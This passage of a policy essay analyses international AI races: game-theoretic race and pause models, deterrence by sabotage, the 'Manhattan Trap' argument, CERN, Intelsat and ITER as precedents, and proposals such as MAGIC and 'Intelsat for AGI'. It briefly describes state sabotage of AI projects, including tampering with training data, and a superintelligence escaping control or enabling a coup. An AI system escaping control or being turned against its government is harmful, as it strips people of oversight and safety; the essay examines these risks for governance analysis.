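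Even if a country knew its lead in months accurately, it would not know how much caution it could take without being overtaken. In the race model, d measures a lead relative to the advantage a rival could gain by skipping precautions. A three-month lead might be plenty if the necessary precautions took two weeks, but even a year might be too little if researchers needed two years to learn how to control the system.

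Supporters of a national programme hope that a country with a comfortable lead would use some of it to be careful. The race model supports this, but largely leaves out what the laggard might do in desperation. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable will not use a risky technology before it catches up, but high enmity can change this. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in a related 2021 model by Stafford and others, a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that developers who fall behind become less careful.

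Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give the lagging state a larger role. In their model, two states each decide whether to race or pause, and racing to victory brings a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure based partly on surveys of AI researchers. They express the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely, so a value of 2 means a catastrophe would be twice as bad as winning safely would be good.

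Roussel and his co-authors calculate when each of two rival states would pause if the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology. If the states are level, each will join the other's pause only if it rates the harm from a catastrophe at about 1.6 or higher, and will pause alone only at about 8.9 or higher. If one state has a lead of 0.2, it will readily join a pause because it is already likely to win, but the laggard will join only at about 3.6 or higher. When the harm is rated between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races on to overtake it, an outcome the paper calls "Subversion".

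A lead can make the leading state more cautious while making an agreement harder to reach. That state might respond by hiding how far ahead it is. Roussel and colleagues suspect that uncertainty about the gap would make a pause easier to sustain, but they have not modelled this. The Cold War missile race is a reason to doubt it, because uncertainty about the gap led the United States to build up faster.

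### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that is losing could also try to stop the winner. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that any attempt by one state to monopolise superintelligence would give its rivals two reasons to attack. The state might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else. It predicts that rivals would therefore disable the project before it succeeded, and that a state that expected this would not start. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

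A rival state could begin with spying and move on to covert sabotage. An insider might tamper with the training data, or hackers might damage the training process so that the system performed badly. Training is unpredictable enough that the developer might blame bad luck. If this failed, the rival could openly hack the data centre's cooling system or a nearby power station. As a last resort, it could bomb the data centre or threaten something unrelated to AI.

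Defending against all this would be difficult. Hendrycks and his co-authors estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could cost several hundred billion dollars. It would still be vulnerable to hackers, disloyal employees and attacks during construction. Hendrycks and his co-authors also doubt that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence in an American desert would succeed, because satellites could easily see it and many of its best researchers would be Chinese citizens.

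They think this threat already restrains states without any treaty, but their historical examples support that claim poorly. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country, and both built large arsenals. Stuxnet, a computer program that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment equipment, is a better example because governments actually carried out the sabotage, though Iran was much weaker than China or the United States.

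### Deterrence needs visibility

To sabotage a project in time, a rival must know that it exists, which data centres it uses and roughly how close it is to success. Nuclear deterrence requires less of this knowledge, because a government would rarely fail to detect a nuclear attack on its cities. Sabotage has to happen before the project succeeds, and if an intelligence explosion took only a few months, a rival's spies might report it too late.

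Hendrycks and colleagues expect spies to learn enough about a hidden programme, because an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would let them into most AI companies. They also want states to reveal more so that attacks become less likely. A government could demand inspections under threat of sabotage. To protect commercial and military secrets, AI inspectors might examine a rival's code and report only whether the site was building a dangerous new system. States could also put large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

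These measures would give a government reason to be open about some things. If an attacker can't tell a superintelligence project from a data centre that runs chatbots, it may attack both or neither. A government that only wants to sell AI services therefore benefits from letting rivals confirm this. Hiding a project's existence helps a government only while the secrecy is perfect. Once rumours spread, a rival that can't tell whether they are true has to decide whether to attack, and it might attack a country that has no such project.

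In 2025 David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a critique of MAIM that identifies changes the proposal would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. Deciding when to attack is difficult because companies already use AI to improve AI, and there is no agreed point at which this becomes an attempt at monopoly. A state might attack early and start a war over ordinary research, or wait for certainty and act too late.

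Quiet sabotage also fits poorly with deterrence. A threat can deter a government only if it knows about the threat, and Hendrycks and his co-authors say that each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge. But the attacks they most want states to prepare work best when the victim doesn't notice them. A government might respond to a series of failed training runs by spending more on its programme, without realising that anyone had tried to stop it.

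Harris and Harris fear that a rival with spies good enough to sabotage a system might steal it instead. For a country that is behind, a stolen copy could be more useful than delaying the leader. If the leader secured its model weights well, theft would be harder but sabotage would become more attractive, which could increase the danger of a physical attack.

A country that bombed an American data centre would also risk retaliation from a nuclear power, so it might doubt that it would carry out its own threat to do so. It might still attack if it thought it could keep the fighting limited. In *Intelligence Rising*, a war game described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), players who were losing the race regularly went to war. This is weak evidence of what governments would do, because players risk nothing by starting an imaginary war, but it shows that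 the idea occurs to people readily. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Such a war could also disrupt AI development everywhere by cutting off Taiwan's chips.

Some strategists would rather prepare for a rival's success than try to prevent it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against AI-enabled military attacks, whatever path the technology takes. An advantage of this strategy is that it doesn't require an accurate picture of a secret programme. But it could weaken deterrence by sabotage, which depends on each side's AI projects remaining vulnerable. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare this mutual vulnerability to the 1972 treaty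 in which the superpowers limited their missile defences, and they want states to agree not to fortify their data centres.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that if the assumptions behind the case for racing to superintelligence are true, racing is extremely dangerous. Those assumptions are that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival.

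If superintelligence could defeat any army, it might also be able to disable a country's nuclear weapons before they could be launched. China and Russia would then have reason to treat an American project as a threat to their existence. They might risk a limited attack on its data centres or chip factories, because waiting could mean permanent defeat. A state that races to build superintelligence because of the power it would bring must expect its rivals to see the same stakes and be willing to fight over them.

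Katzke and Futerman describe three ways the United States might avoid this danger. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no need to race them. It might hide its progress, but they doubt that it could conceal the energy use, supply chains and researchers such a large project needs. Finally, its rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

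They argue that a decisive advantage requires very fast progress, since slow progress would give other states time to catch up or intervene. But fast progress also gives researchers less time to learn how to control each new system, and a system able to defeat every army would be especially dangerous if it escaped control. The winner is therefore most likely to lose control under the same conditions that make winning most valuable.

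The final danger, described by Kokotajlo, is that whoever controls an obedient superintelligence could overthrow their own government. American supporters of a race usually want to protect democracy from China. Katzke and Futerman answer that a system built quickly, secretly and without public debate could end American democracy even if the United States won.

Their argument is strongest against someone who holds all the beliefs they start from. Someone who expects AI to change military power gradually can reject the first belief and still want the United States to stay ahead, as Chessen and Martell do. A government might also race because its leaders want glory, votes or domination, but the model assumes that states seek only survival. And the paper doesn't show that restraint is always better for a country acting alone. In one of its examples, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent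 chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, so it will build if it considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control.

In that example, the United States would hold back if it put the chance of Chinese success below 10 per cent. A secret Chinese programme would make it hard for the United States to be that confident, even if the programme were failing. Beijing would have the same difficulty judging a secret American programme.

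### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the danger of superintelligence creates a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so, and to race if it expects the other to race. People who consider a race unavoidable often describe it instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced.

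The difference is what a state gains by racing while its rival holds back. The figures below are invented, and larger numbers are better.

| | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 each | 4 each |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 each |
| One races and the other holds back | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other | 5 for the racer, 0 for the other |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that knows its rival will hold back should race, because racing alone is worth 5 and mutual restraint is worth 4. In the trust dilemma it should hold back, because mutual restraint is still worth 4 but racing alone is worth only 3. Racing alone might be worth less if it risked war and loss of control for a prize that the state did not badly need. But holding back alone is the worst outcome in both games, so a state that fears its rival will race might race even in a trust dilemma.

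Let p be the chance that a state's rival holds back. In the trust dilemma, holding back is worth 4p on average, while racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding back is therefore better only if 4p is more than p + 2, which requires p to be more than two-thirds. A state that thought its rival 60 per cent likely to hold back would race, even though both states would prefer that neither did.

Katzke and Futerman use more optimistic numbers. They value mutual restraint at 10, mutual racing at 1, racing alone at 2 and being the only one to hold back at 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is above about 11 per cent. They conclude that an agreement could survive even if checks were far from perfect. That follows if mutual restraint is so much better than any alternative, but they chose the numbers to illustrate the game, not from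 evidence.

Other researchers disagree about which game rival states are playing. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, combines the two views, according to Roussel and colleagues, in a model that includes the money states earn from AI before they reach AGI and their beliefs about its costs and timing. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation. In Roussel's own model, two evenly matched states race if they think a catastrophe would do fairly little harm, face a trust dilemma if they think it would do serious harm, and pause regardless of each other if they think it would be ruinous.

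Governments may disagree about whether they are in a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel and colleagues think fear of losing control is growing, citing the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023. Clayton's warning about the risk of not being first suggests that the official in charge of the American task force worries more about losing the race. If one government thinks it is in a trust dilemma and the other thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma, the first has little reason to hold back.

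Secrecy makes a trust dilemma harder to resolve, because a government that means to hold back has to convince its rival, and its promise is not very convincing if the rival cannot see whether the government is keeping it. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models a similar problem among companies. When the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, each company wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If the companies cannot clearly see who has stopped, the result is a war of attrition, in which each carries on and waits for the others to give up.

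Visibility could also help in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a state that cheats on an agreement has some chance of being caught early enough for its rival to start racing too. Cheating is then worth 5 if it goes unnoticed but only 2 if it is caught. With these payoffs, a chance of detection above one-third makes honesty more attractive, provided that detection comes before the cheater has finished.

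Governments still have reasons to resist inspection. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections that show a state is keeping its word may also reveal its military weaknesses. The problem is smaller when inspectors can easily tell a weapon from civilian technology and when the technology is not part of everyday life. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence projects would meet both conditions, because they would need the largest data centres and the economy would not yet depend on them. But companies already use some of the largest data centres to train general-purpose systems that they sell to the public. An inspector could confirm the size of a training run without knowing whether its owner wanted a better product or a decisive lead over every other country.

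## What made CERN and Intelsat work?

CERN, the European physics laboratory, gave each member one vote, stayed out of military work and published its results. Intelsat, which ran the first global system of communications satellites, sold a commercial service and gave the United States most of the votes. Despite these differences, members of both could keep their most sensitive technology out of the project, which would be much harder with superintelligence.

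### CERN's rules

CERN took about five years to set up. Kowarski, in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*, documents the main steps: a message from the physicist Louis de Broglie to a conference in Lausanne in 1949, a resolution by the UN's scientific and cultural agency in 1950, and an agreement in 1952 to plan a laboratory. The final treaty is dated 1 July 1953 and took effect on 29 September 1954.

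The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (UK Treaty Series, 1960) lists CERN's twelve founders: Belgium, Britain, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, West Germany and Yugoslavia. Each had one vote on the governing council but paid according to its national income. Britain and France each paid 23.84 per cent of the costs, while Greece paid 0.97 per cent. Britain, France and West Germany together paid 65 per cent and had a quarter of the votes.

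The large countries accepted this partly because the treaty limited what the small ones could make them pay for. After the first few years, no country had to pay more than 25 per cent of the cost of the basic programme. The treaty also described that programme in detail, down to the energies of its two particle accelerators. Any further programme needed the approval of two-thirds of all members, and a country that didn't want to take part didn't have to pay. Small countries could still outvote large ones on the annual budget, which at first needed only a simple majority. The 1971 revision of the treaty, CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), raised the requirement to two-thirds of the members voting.

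Other rules made CERN stable enough to build machines that would take years to finish. The treaty could take effect only once at least seven countries had joined, including Switzerland as the host, and together accounted for at least 75 per cent of the contributions. Members could not give notice of withdrawal for the first seven years. The director and staff could not take instructions from any government, and members promised not to try to influence them.

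The treaty also barred CERN from work for military purposes and required it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. But any member could withhold information if it thought sharing would harm its security. Britain, which already had an atomic bomb, could therefore join without telling the other members anything about it.

### Why governments agreed, and why "CERN for AI" misleads

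European governments had two main reasons to accept these terms. The largest accelerators were too expensive for any of them to build comfortably alone, and research into how particles behave at very high energies had no direct military use, so it didn't much matter who else learned the results. Communist Yugoslavia and neutral Sweden and Switzerland could therefore join the same laboratory as members of NATO. Favre (2017), in *Overview of the Governance Structure of CERN*, adds that the founders wanted to restore Europe's scientific standing and encourage peaceful collaboration after the war.

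Neither of the main reasons CERN and Intelsat worked applies well to superintelligence. Companies already pay for frontier AI, and some governments could too, although smaller countries might need to share the cost. The results could also have enormous military use.

The phrase "CERN for AI" is also misleading because CERN never had a monopoly on particle physics. Its treaty required it to cooperate with its members' national laboratories and to avoid duplicating their work where it could, but did not require those laboratories to stop their own research. The United States and the Soviet Union, which were not members, built large accelerators of their own. A shared project meant to end the race to superintelligence would have to stop its competitors, and CERN's history does not show how to do that.

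CERN also publishes its results, whereas most plans for a shared superintelligence project would keep the model weights secret. CERN's rules would forbid this if the weights counted as results. A closed project with a monopoly would be close to the opposite of CERN, even if a government used CERN's name for it. CERN is a better precedent for research that everyone can safely see, such as methods for testing AI systems or for checking that countries keep an agreement.

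### Intelsat's rules

The United States started Intelsat mainly to win influence abroad. In April 1961, two days after the Soviet Union put the first man in space, President John F. Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. They recommended a moon landing and a global satellite system, as the country already led in satellite technology (William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, Forethought, 2025).

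The main alternative to Intelsat was a private system owned by the telephone company AT&T, which would probably have come into service sooner. But it would have mostly served rich countries, since most international calls were between the United States and Europe. AT&T wanted satellites at medium altitude, which move across the sky and so need expensive ground stations to track them. The US government preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on Earth and can serve poorer countries more cheaply. It hoped satellite communications would help keep those countries from turning communist.

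In 1962 Congress authorised a new private company, Comsat, to build the system with other countries. The president appointed three of its 15 directors, and its public shareholders and the telecommunications companies that owned shares chose six each. According to COMSAT (1978), the company dates from 1 February 1963 and had a mandate to proceed as quickly as practicable.

The Americans negotiated with a small group of allies and left out the United Nations, where they feared the Soviet Union would cause delays and poorer countries would want one vote each. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system, but they didn't have the technology. The negotiators reached an interim agreement in August 1964, two years after the act of Congress.

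The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists 19 prospective members and gives each a quota, a single percentage that set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. The negotiators based the quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic, which favoured the United States. Comsat, which represented the United States, had 61 per cent, Britain had 8.4 per cent, and France and West Germany had 6.1 per cent each. Comsat's share of the estimated $200 million total cost was $122 million.

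Comsat, the American member, had 61 of the 100 votes. Ordinary decisions needed only a simple majority, so Comsat could make them alone. But 14 important matters, including the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, required at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had, or 73.5 in total. Neither Comsat nor the other members together could decide these matters alone.

The negotiators also made sure that Europe could not block the system forever. If the members failed to agree on certain budgets, contracts or launches within 60 days, Comsat needed only 8.5 extra votes. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5, so with their support Comsat could go ahead even if every European member objected.

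New members could join, and existing members' quotas would shrink to make room for them. But newcomers could never have more than 17 per cent in total, so each original member would keep at least 83 per cent of its quota. The United States' quota therefore could not fall below about 50.6 per cent. MacAskill and Hadshar report that members made most decisions unanimously, though unanimity is easier to reach when everyone knows who would win a vote.

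In exchange for their investment, members got satellite service, a financial return and a chance to win contracts. Comsat, as manager, had to choose the best equipment at the best price. If two bids were about equally good, it had to try to spread the work among members according to their quotas. Members could use inventions from the project in the satellite system without paying royalties, but this right did not cover launch technology. A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a nuclear warhead, so the exception let the Americans share satellite technology while keeping missile technology to themselves. Armed forces also built separate satellite systems for secret communications.

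Intelsat launched its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965. The agreement set a target of basic global coverage by late 1967, but Intelsat didn't reach it until 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

### How the United States lost control

The Europeans accepted American dominance of Intelsat in 1964 partly because the agreement was temporary. It required the United States to call a conference on a permanent one, and both sides expected Europe to have better technology and a stronger bargaining position by then. The talks lasted from 1969 to 1971, and the new agreement took effect in February 1973.

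The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) tied each member's investment to its use of the system, but capped each member's share of the board's votes at 40 per cent. Any votes above the cap went equally to the other board members. An important decision needed the support of either at least four board members with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three board members, however many votes they held. With 40 per cent, the United States could still stop the others from reaching two-thirds, but a nearly united board could overrule it. An international director-general took over management from Comsat after a transition that ended in 1979.

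The new agreement also weakened Intelsat's monopoly by letting members set up separate satellite systems after consulting Intelsat, which could only make recommendations. Membership had grown to 85 countries by the early 1970s, according to *Market Developments in the Global Satellite Services Industry* (Hecker, 2005), a statement to Congress by an official of its audit office. Even with separate systems allowed, Intelsat remained the only wholesale provider of some international services, such as telephone calls by satellite, until the early 1980s.

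American policy and new technology then ended the monopoly. In 1984 President Ronald Reagan decided that competition was in the national interest. A private company, PanAmSat, began launching satellites for a rival global system in 1988, and undersea fibre-optic cables took much of the telephone traffic. Competitors complained that Intelsat often paid no tax and was immune from lawsuits, and that many of its owners were also regulators who decided whether competitors could enter a country's market. Some of Intelsat's members thought intergovernmental decision-making was too slow for the new market. Intelsat became a private company on 18 July 2001, and four private investors bought it in 2005.

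The original project had succeeded in building a global network long before this, but Intelsat's special position had depended heavily on its most powerful member, the United States. In 1965 the US government had banned launches of rival communications satellites from the country, and until 1979 Western Europe had no rocket that could put large communications satellites into geostationary orbit. Once the United States wanted competition and other countries could launch satellites, the treaty alone could not preserve Intelsat's monopoly.

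### What MacAskill and Hadshar conclude

MacAskill and Hadshar think Intelsat shows that several governments can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic importance. They stress that the United States could have built the system alone but chose not to, because sharing it would win more influence. They also think weighted voting could let the United States keep primary control of an AGI project while giving its allies a real say. In their view, founders should start with a few allies and an interim agreement, because getting everyone to agree on everything first could take too long.

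The founders of a shared project can also choose which version of a technology to build. The United States chose geostationary satellites because it preferred the results, though they were probably not the fastest route to an international satellite system. A shared AI project could similarly fund safer systems and forbid dangerous ones, even if the dangerous ones were easier to build. But the American government was serving its own interests, and it knew that the Soviet Union was behind in communications satellites. Choosing a slower route would be harder in a close race with another state.

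MacAskill and Hadshar admit that AGI differs from satellites in important ways. It would have much greater military value, so the United States might refuse to share it, and American export laws could hinder sharing even if it agreed. Governments had developed much of the early satellite technology, whereas private companies lead in AI and own almost all the specialised chips. The United States also depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites, since it needs chips from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands. Allies therefore have more reason to expect good terms, but they could also hold out longer for them.

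"Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance" argues that Intelsat would be a promising model if governments wanted a shared AGI project, but it doesn't argue that such a project is a good idea. It also leaves open how members could enforce an agreement if one of them gained a decisive lead. This is a serious gap, because that is when allies would most need enforcement.

### ITER and the cost of sharing

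ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in the south of France, shows how slow and expensive a shared project can be. Its members are China, Europe, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* traces the idea to 1985. According to Gizmodo, citing Scientific American, the reactor costs more than $22 billion, four times the initial estimates.

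In 2024 ITER's managers replaced their 2016 schedule, delaying experiments with deuterium and tritium, the fuel for the main fusion tests, by four years, from 2035 to 2039. The planned start moved from 2025 to 2034, but this exaggerates the delay because the old plan began with a brief test of little scientific value, while the new one begins with a more complete machine and 27 months of research (ITER 2024). ITER's *Press conference* put the additional cost at €5 billion, although the members were still reviewing this figure.

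It is unclear whether sharing caused ITER's delays. Science Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun* (2024) attributes them to the pandemic, faulty components and a pause that the French nuclear regulator demanded. Nuclear Engineering International reports that starting in 2025 would have meant running a machine with known defects. A national project could have had all these problems. Intelsat's slow decisions in the 1990s are better evidence that sharing slows a project, because its members complained about them and private competitors could move faster.

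ITER's membership is more encouraging because the United States, China and Russia have worked together on the same reactor, whereas neither CERN nor Intelsat included all three at the start. But fusion power was decades away, so no member expected the reactor to give a rival a sudden advantage.

### Which conditions does superintelligence meet?

| | CERN | Intelsat | ITER | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
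| **Military value** | Little direct value | Significant, but armed forces had separate systems | Little direct value | Possibly decisive |
| **Commercial value** | Low | High from the start | Possibly high, but distant | Very high |
| **Secrecy** | Duty to publish results | Shared inventions, except launch technology | Rivals work on one machine | Strong reasons to protect the weights |
| **Exclusivity** | None | Near-monopoly for over a decade | None | Necessary if the project is to end the race |
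| **Speed** | About five years from proposal to treaty in force | Two years to agree and five more to cover the globe | Almost 50 years from idea to planned research | Perhaps a few years, with the last advances taking months |

Superintelligence resembles Intelsat most closely in its commercial value. Members could expect a return on their investment, and companies could compete to do the work. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that very large benefits might make agreement easier, because even a small share would be worth a fortune. But a government that feared for its survival would not accept a larger dividend in exchange for letting its rival control the system.

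A superintelligence project would differ from CERN and Intelsat most in its military value. Intelsat's founders could leave rockets out of the agreement and still share a useful satellite system. A superintelligence project could exclude weapons designs and military data, but the same system that discovers medicines might also be able to plan a war or find weaknesses in another country's defences. Its members would therefore have to share control of the sensitive technology itself, which members of CERN and Intelsat did not have to do.

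A shared project might be able to keep out competitors if its members controlled something every competitor needed. American control of rockets protected Intelsat in this way, and control of advanced chips might protect a shared AI project. But the supply of chips depends on several countries, and a rival that already had enough chips could continue its own project.

The record on speed is mixed, but Intelsat's negotiators worked quickly because there were few parties, one of them was far ahead, and they postponed the hardest questions. The United States and its allies might agree on a joint project as quickly. The United States and China would find that harder, since each would have more power to refuse a bad deal and more to fear from giving the other control for even a few years.

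Intelsat's interim agreement is a risky model for a superintelligence project. The Europeans could accept American control in 1964 because they expected more bargaining power later. The Americans also needed other countries to host ground stations and approve radio frequencies, so they could not ignore their partners. If an intelligence explosion happened during the interim period, the leading member might no longer need its partners, and they could not rely on its promise to negotiate a fairer agreement. Allies would therefore have to secure their share of control before the system was built.

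## What would a shared superintelligence project look like?

Four published designs for a shared project are meant to settle who would control it before anyone builds the system. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose one closely guarded laboratory and a ban on advanced AI development everywhere else. In *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) plan a European laboratory for "trustworthy general-purpose AI". They wrote it for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels research organisation, after European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had called for a CERN for AI.

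William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", which Forethought published in January 2026, proposes weighted voting like that of the satellite organisation Intelsat and comes with a draft treaty. Bostrom's Open Global Investment model would leave development to one or more companies and let investors and governments everywhere buy shares in them.

| | MAGIC | CERN for AI | Intelsat for AGI | Open Global Investment |
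|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | Any state that signs the treaty | EU and neighbouring states, Britain, Switzerland and Canada | Nine founders, and others who buy in | Anyone who can buy shares |
| **Votes** | No rule given | Partly by investment | By equity, with 52% for the United States | By share, some with extra votes |
| **Ban on outside projects** | Above 10²⁴ operations | None | Above 10²⁷ operations without permission | Optional |
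| **Secrecy** | Almost total | Strict for dangerous work only | Strict, with divided weights | Whatever the host government requires |
| **Location of compute** | One site, perhaps in Singapore | A central site and several hubs | Half in the United States | Several countries, if security allows |
| **Benefits** | Shared among signatories | Open models, licences and possibly revenue | Profits by investment, with 10% of equity set aside | Dividends and taxes |

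Only MacAskill says his project would eventually build superintelligence. The European laboratory need not start at the frontier, and Bostrom offers his model mainly for the years before full superintelligence.

### Who may join, and what others must give up

MAGIC would be open to every country. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could champion it, perhaps after a few governments had passed bans of their own. Members would forbid any training run on their territory that used more than a set amount of compute. The limit suggested in 2023 was 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the limit in the bills that Sanders and Casar have introduced in Congress. Cloud companies would enforce the limit, since they already track how much compute their customers use. Members would also restrict exports of AI chips to countries that stayed out or cheated. The consortium would have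 to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improved.

Hausenloy and colleagues think inspecting finished systems would not be enough, because a system could become dangerous during training. MacAskill, by contrast, wants a monopoly so that the project could pause for a few months during an intelligence explosion without losing its lead. His limit is 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times MAGIC's, and a developer could exceed it with the project's permission. Inspectors would then check that the new system was not learning to automate AI research.

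MacAskill would also have governments pay for training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. He expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade even without government funding, so the project might need several trillion. Larger runs would bring AGI sooner, and he accepts this because he thinks control over the last stages matters more than delay. This trade-off makes sense only if the ban holds, because if a capable rival stayed out, the project would speed up the race without ending it.

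To make the ban attractive, MacAskill divides non-members into two groups. A country would be "in good standing" if it trained nothing above the limit without permission and did not attack members. It could buy cheap access to the project's models and trade in AI products, and members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. Other countries would lose all AI-related trade and get no such promise. A government with nuclear weapons might take the lack of a promise as a threat.

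The European design has no ban. It also leaves out the United States and China, so it could not end their race and might eventually add a competitor. Petropoulos and colleagues put the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025, but Petropoulos and colleagues argue that the richest developer need not win, because the Chinese company DeepSeek succeeded with relatively modest resources. Bostrom doubts that any joint project now feasible would be big enough to take a commanding lead unless governments also agreed to stop their own projects.

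### How members would vote

MAGIC would hold a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, but its designers give no rule for deciding how to use it. *Taking control* (2023), which also proposes the consortium, says MAGIC would put advanced AI under democratic oversight by the whole world. That could mean one vote for each country, which the largest powers would probably reject, or votes weighted by money or population, which would let a few countries outvote the rest. The choice matters more for MAGIC than for the other designs, because nobody outside the consortium could lawfully build a competing system.

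Petropoulos and colleagues propose a board with one political representative from each member country, whose voting power would depend partly on how much the country invested. Major decisions would need a weighted supermajority, but the founders would negotiate the threshold later. The board would choose the executive director, admit new members and approve the most important decisions about scaling up and releasing models. It would stay out of daily work, because governments might otherwise steer money towards their own companies.

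This division is the proposal's main answer to the objection that international projects decide too slowly. The director could hire and dismiss the other leaders, and the heads of research programmes would report directly to the leadership. The laboratory would also set out beforehand which advances in AI should trigger extra checks, so that members would not have to work this out during a crisis. Its legal form would be a Joint Undertaking, a type of partnership already available under EU law. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking for European supercomputers, was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it, whereas CERN took about five years. But a laboratory that starts quickly may still lack staff. EuroHPC had only 36 staff at the end of 2023 because it struggled to find specialists.

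Under MacAskill's proposal, the founding countries would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and four countries important to chipmaking: Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Votes would be allocated according to ownership shares in the project.

| Owner | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
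| Countries in good standing | 10% |
| Buyers outside the founding group, including companies | 23% |

Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone, without negotiating. MacAskill says this would make the plan more acceptable to Washington and allow quick decisions.

Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders. These include choosing the company that builds the system, limiting the goals it is trained to have, deploying a model and releasing its weights. Starting or pausing a training run is not on the list, although a general safety policy for the work would need two-thirds of the votes. Under the rules as written, the United States might therefore be able to order the run that produced superintelligence and need its partners' consent only to use the result.

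The United States would have a veto over major decisions because everyone else together would hold only 48 per cent of the equity. Its allies could also block a major decision, but only as a group, since approval would require six of the nine founders and four would have to refuse. The eight smaller founders would own a little under 2 per cent each on average, so four of them could block a decision with about 7.5 per cent of the equity. That is a substantial check for such a small stake, and it is the best reason to call the project shared.

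The check is missing from the draft treaty. MacAskill's summary requires the agreement of six founders, but the treaty text asks only for two-thirds of the vote share. This matters because companies could own equity in the project but could not vote. Suppose they bought the whole 23 per cent. Only 77 per cent of the equity would then carry votes, and the American share of those votes would be

52 ÷ 77 = 67.5 per cent,

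which is just over two-thirds. The United States could then make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. It would pass the threshold as soon as companies owned 22 of the 23 per cent.

The United States might have a two-thirds majority from the first day, before companies buy any shares. MacAskill wants to sell the 23 per cent in stages to pay for successive training runs. If unsold shares carry no votes, the United States would start with 67.5 per cent of the vote and fall below two-thirds only as other countries bought shares. It is also unclear whether the 10 per cent set aside for countries in good standing would carry votes. If neither those shares nor the unsold ones did, the United States would start with 52 votes out of 67, or nearly 78 per cent.

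Better drafting could fix these problems. The treaty could include the rule about six founders, or require two-thirds of all equity instead of two-thirds of the votes. The original Intelsat agreement had a similar safeguard. MacAskill calls his note work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong, but the example still shows that small differences in a treaty's wording could leave eight partners as minority investors.

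Bostrom's model separates ownership from control more openly. In his illustration, a Class A share carries one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A shares, but the other classes might be reserved for founders or for citizens of countries that had accepted common rules for responsible AI. If founders owned 1 per cent of the company in Class C shares and all the rest were Class A, every 100 shares would carry 1,099 votes. A foreign government that owned a fifth of the company would have 20 of those votes, or less than 2 per cent. Bostrom would prefer to spread votes more widely, but founders could easily use this structure to keep control.

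### Keeping the work secret in several countries

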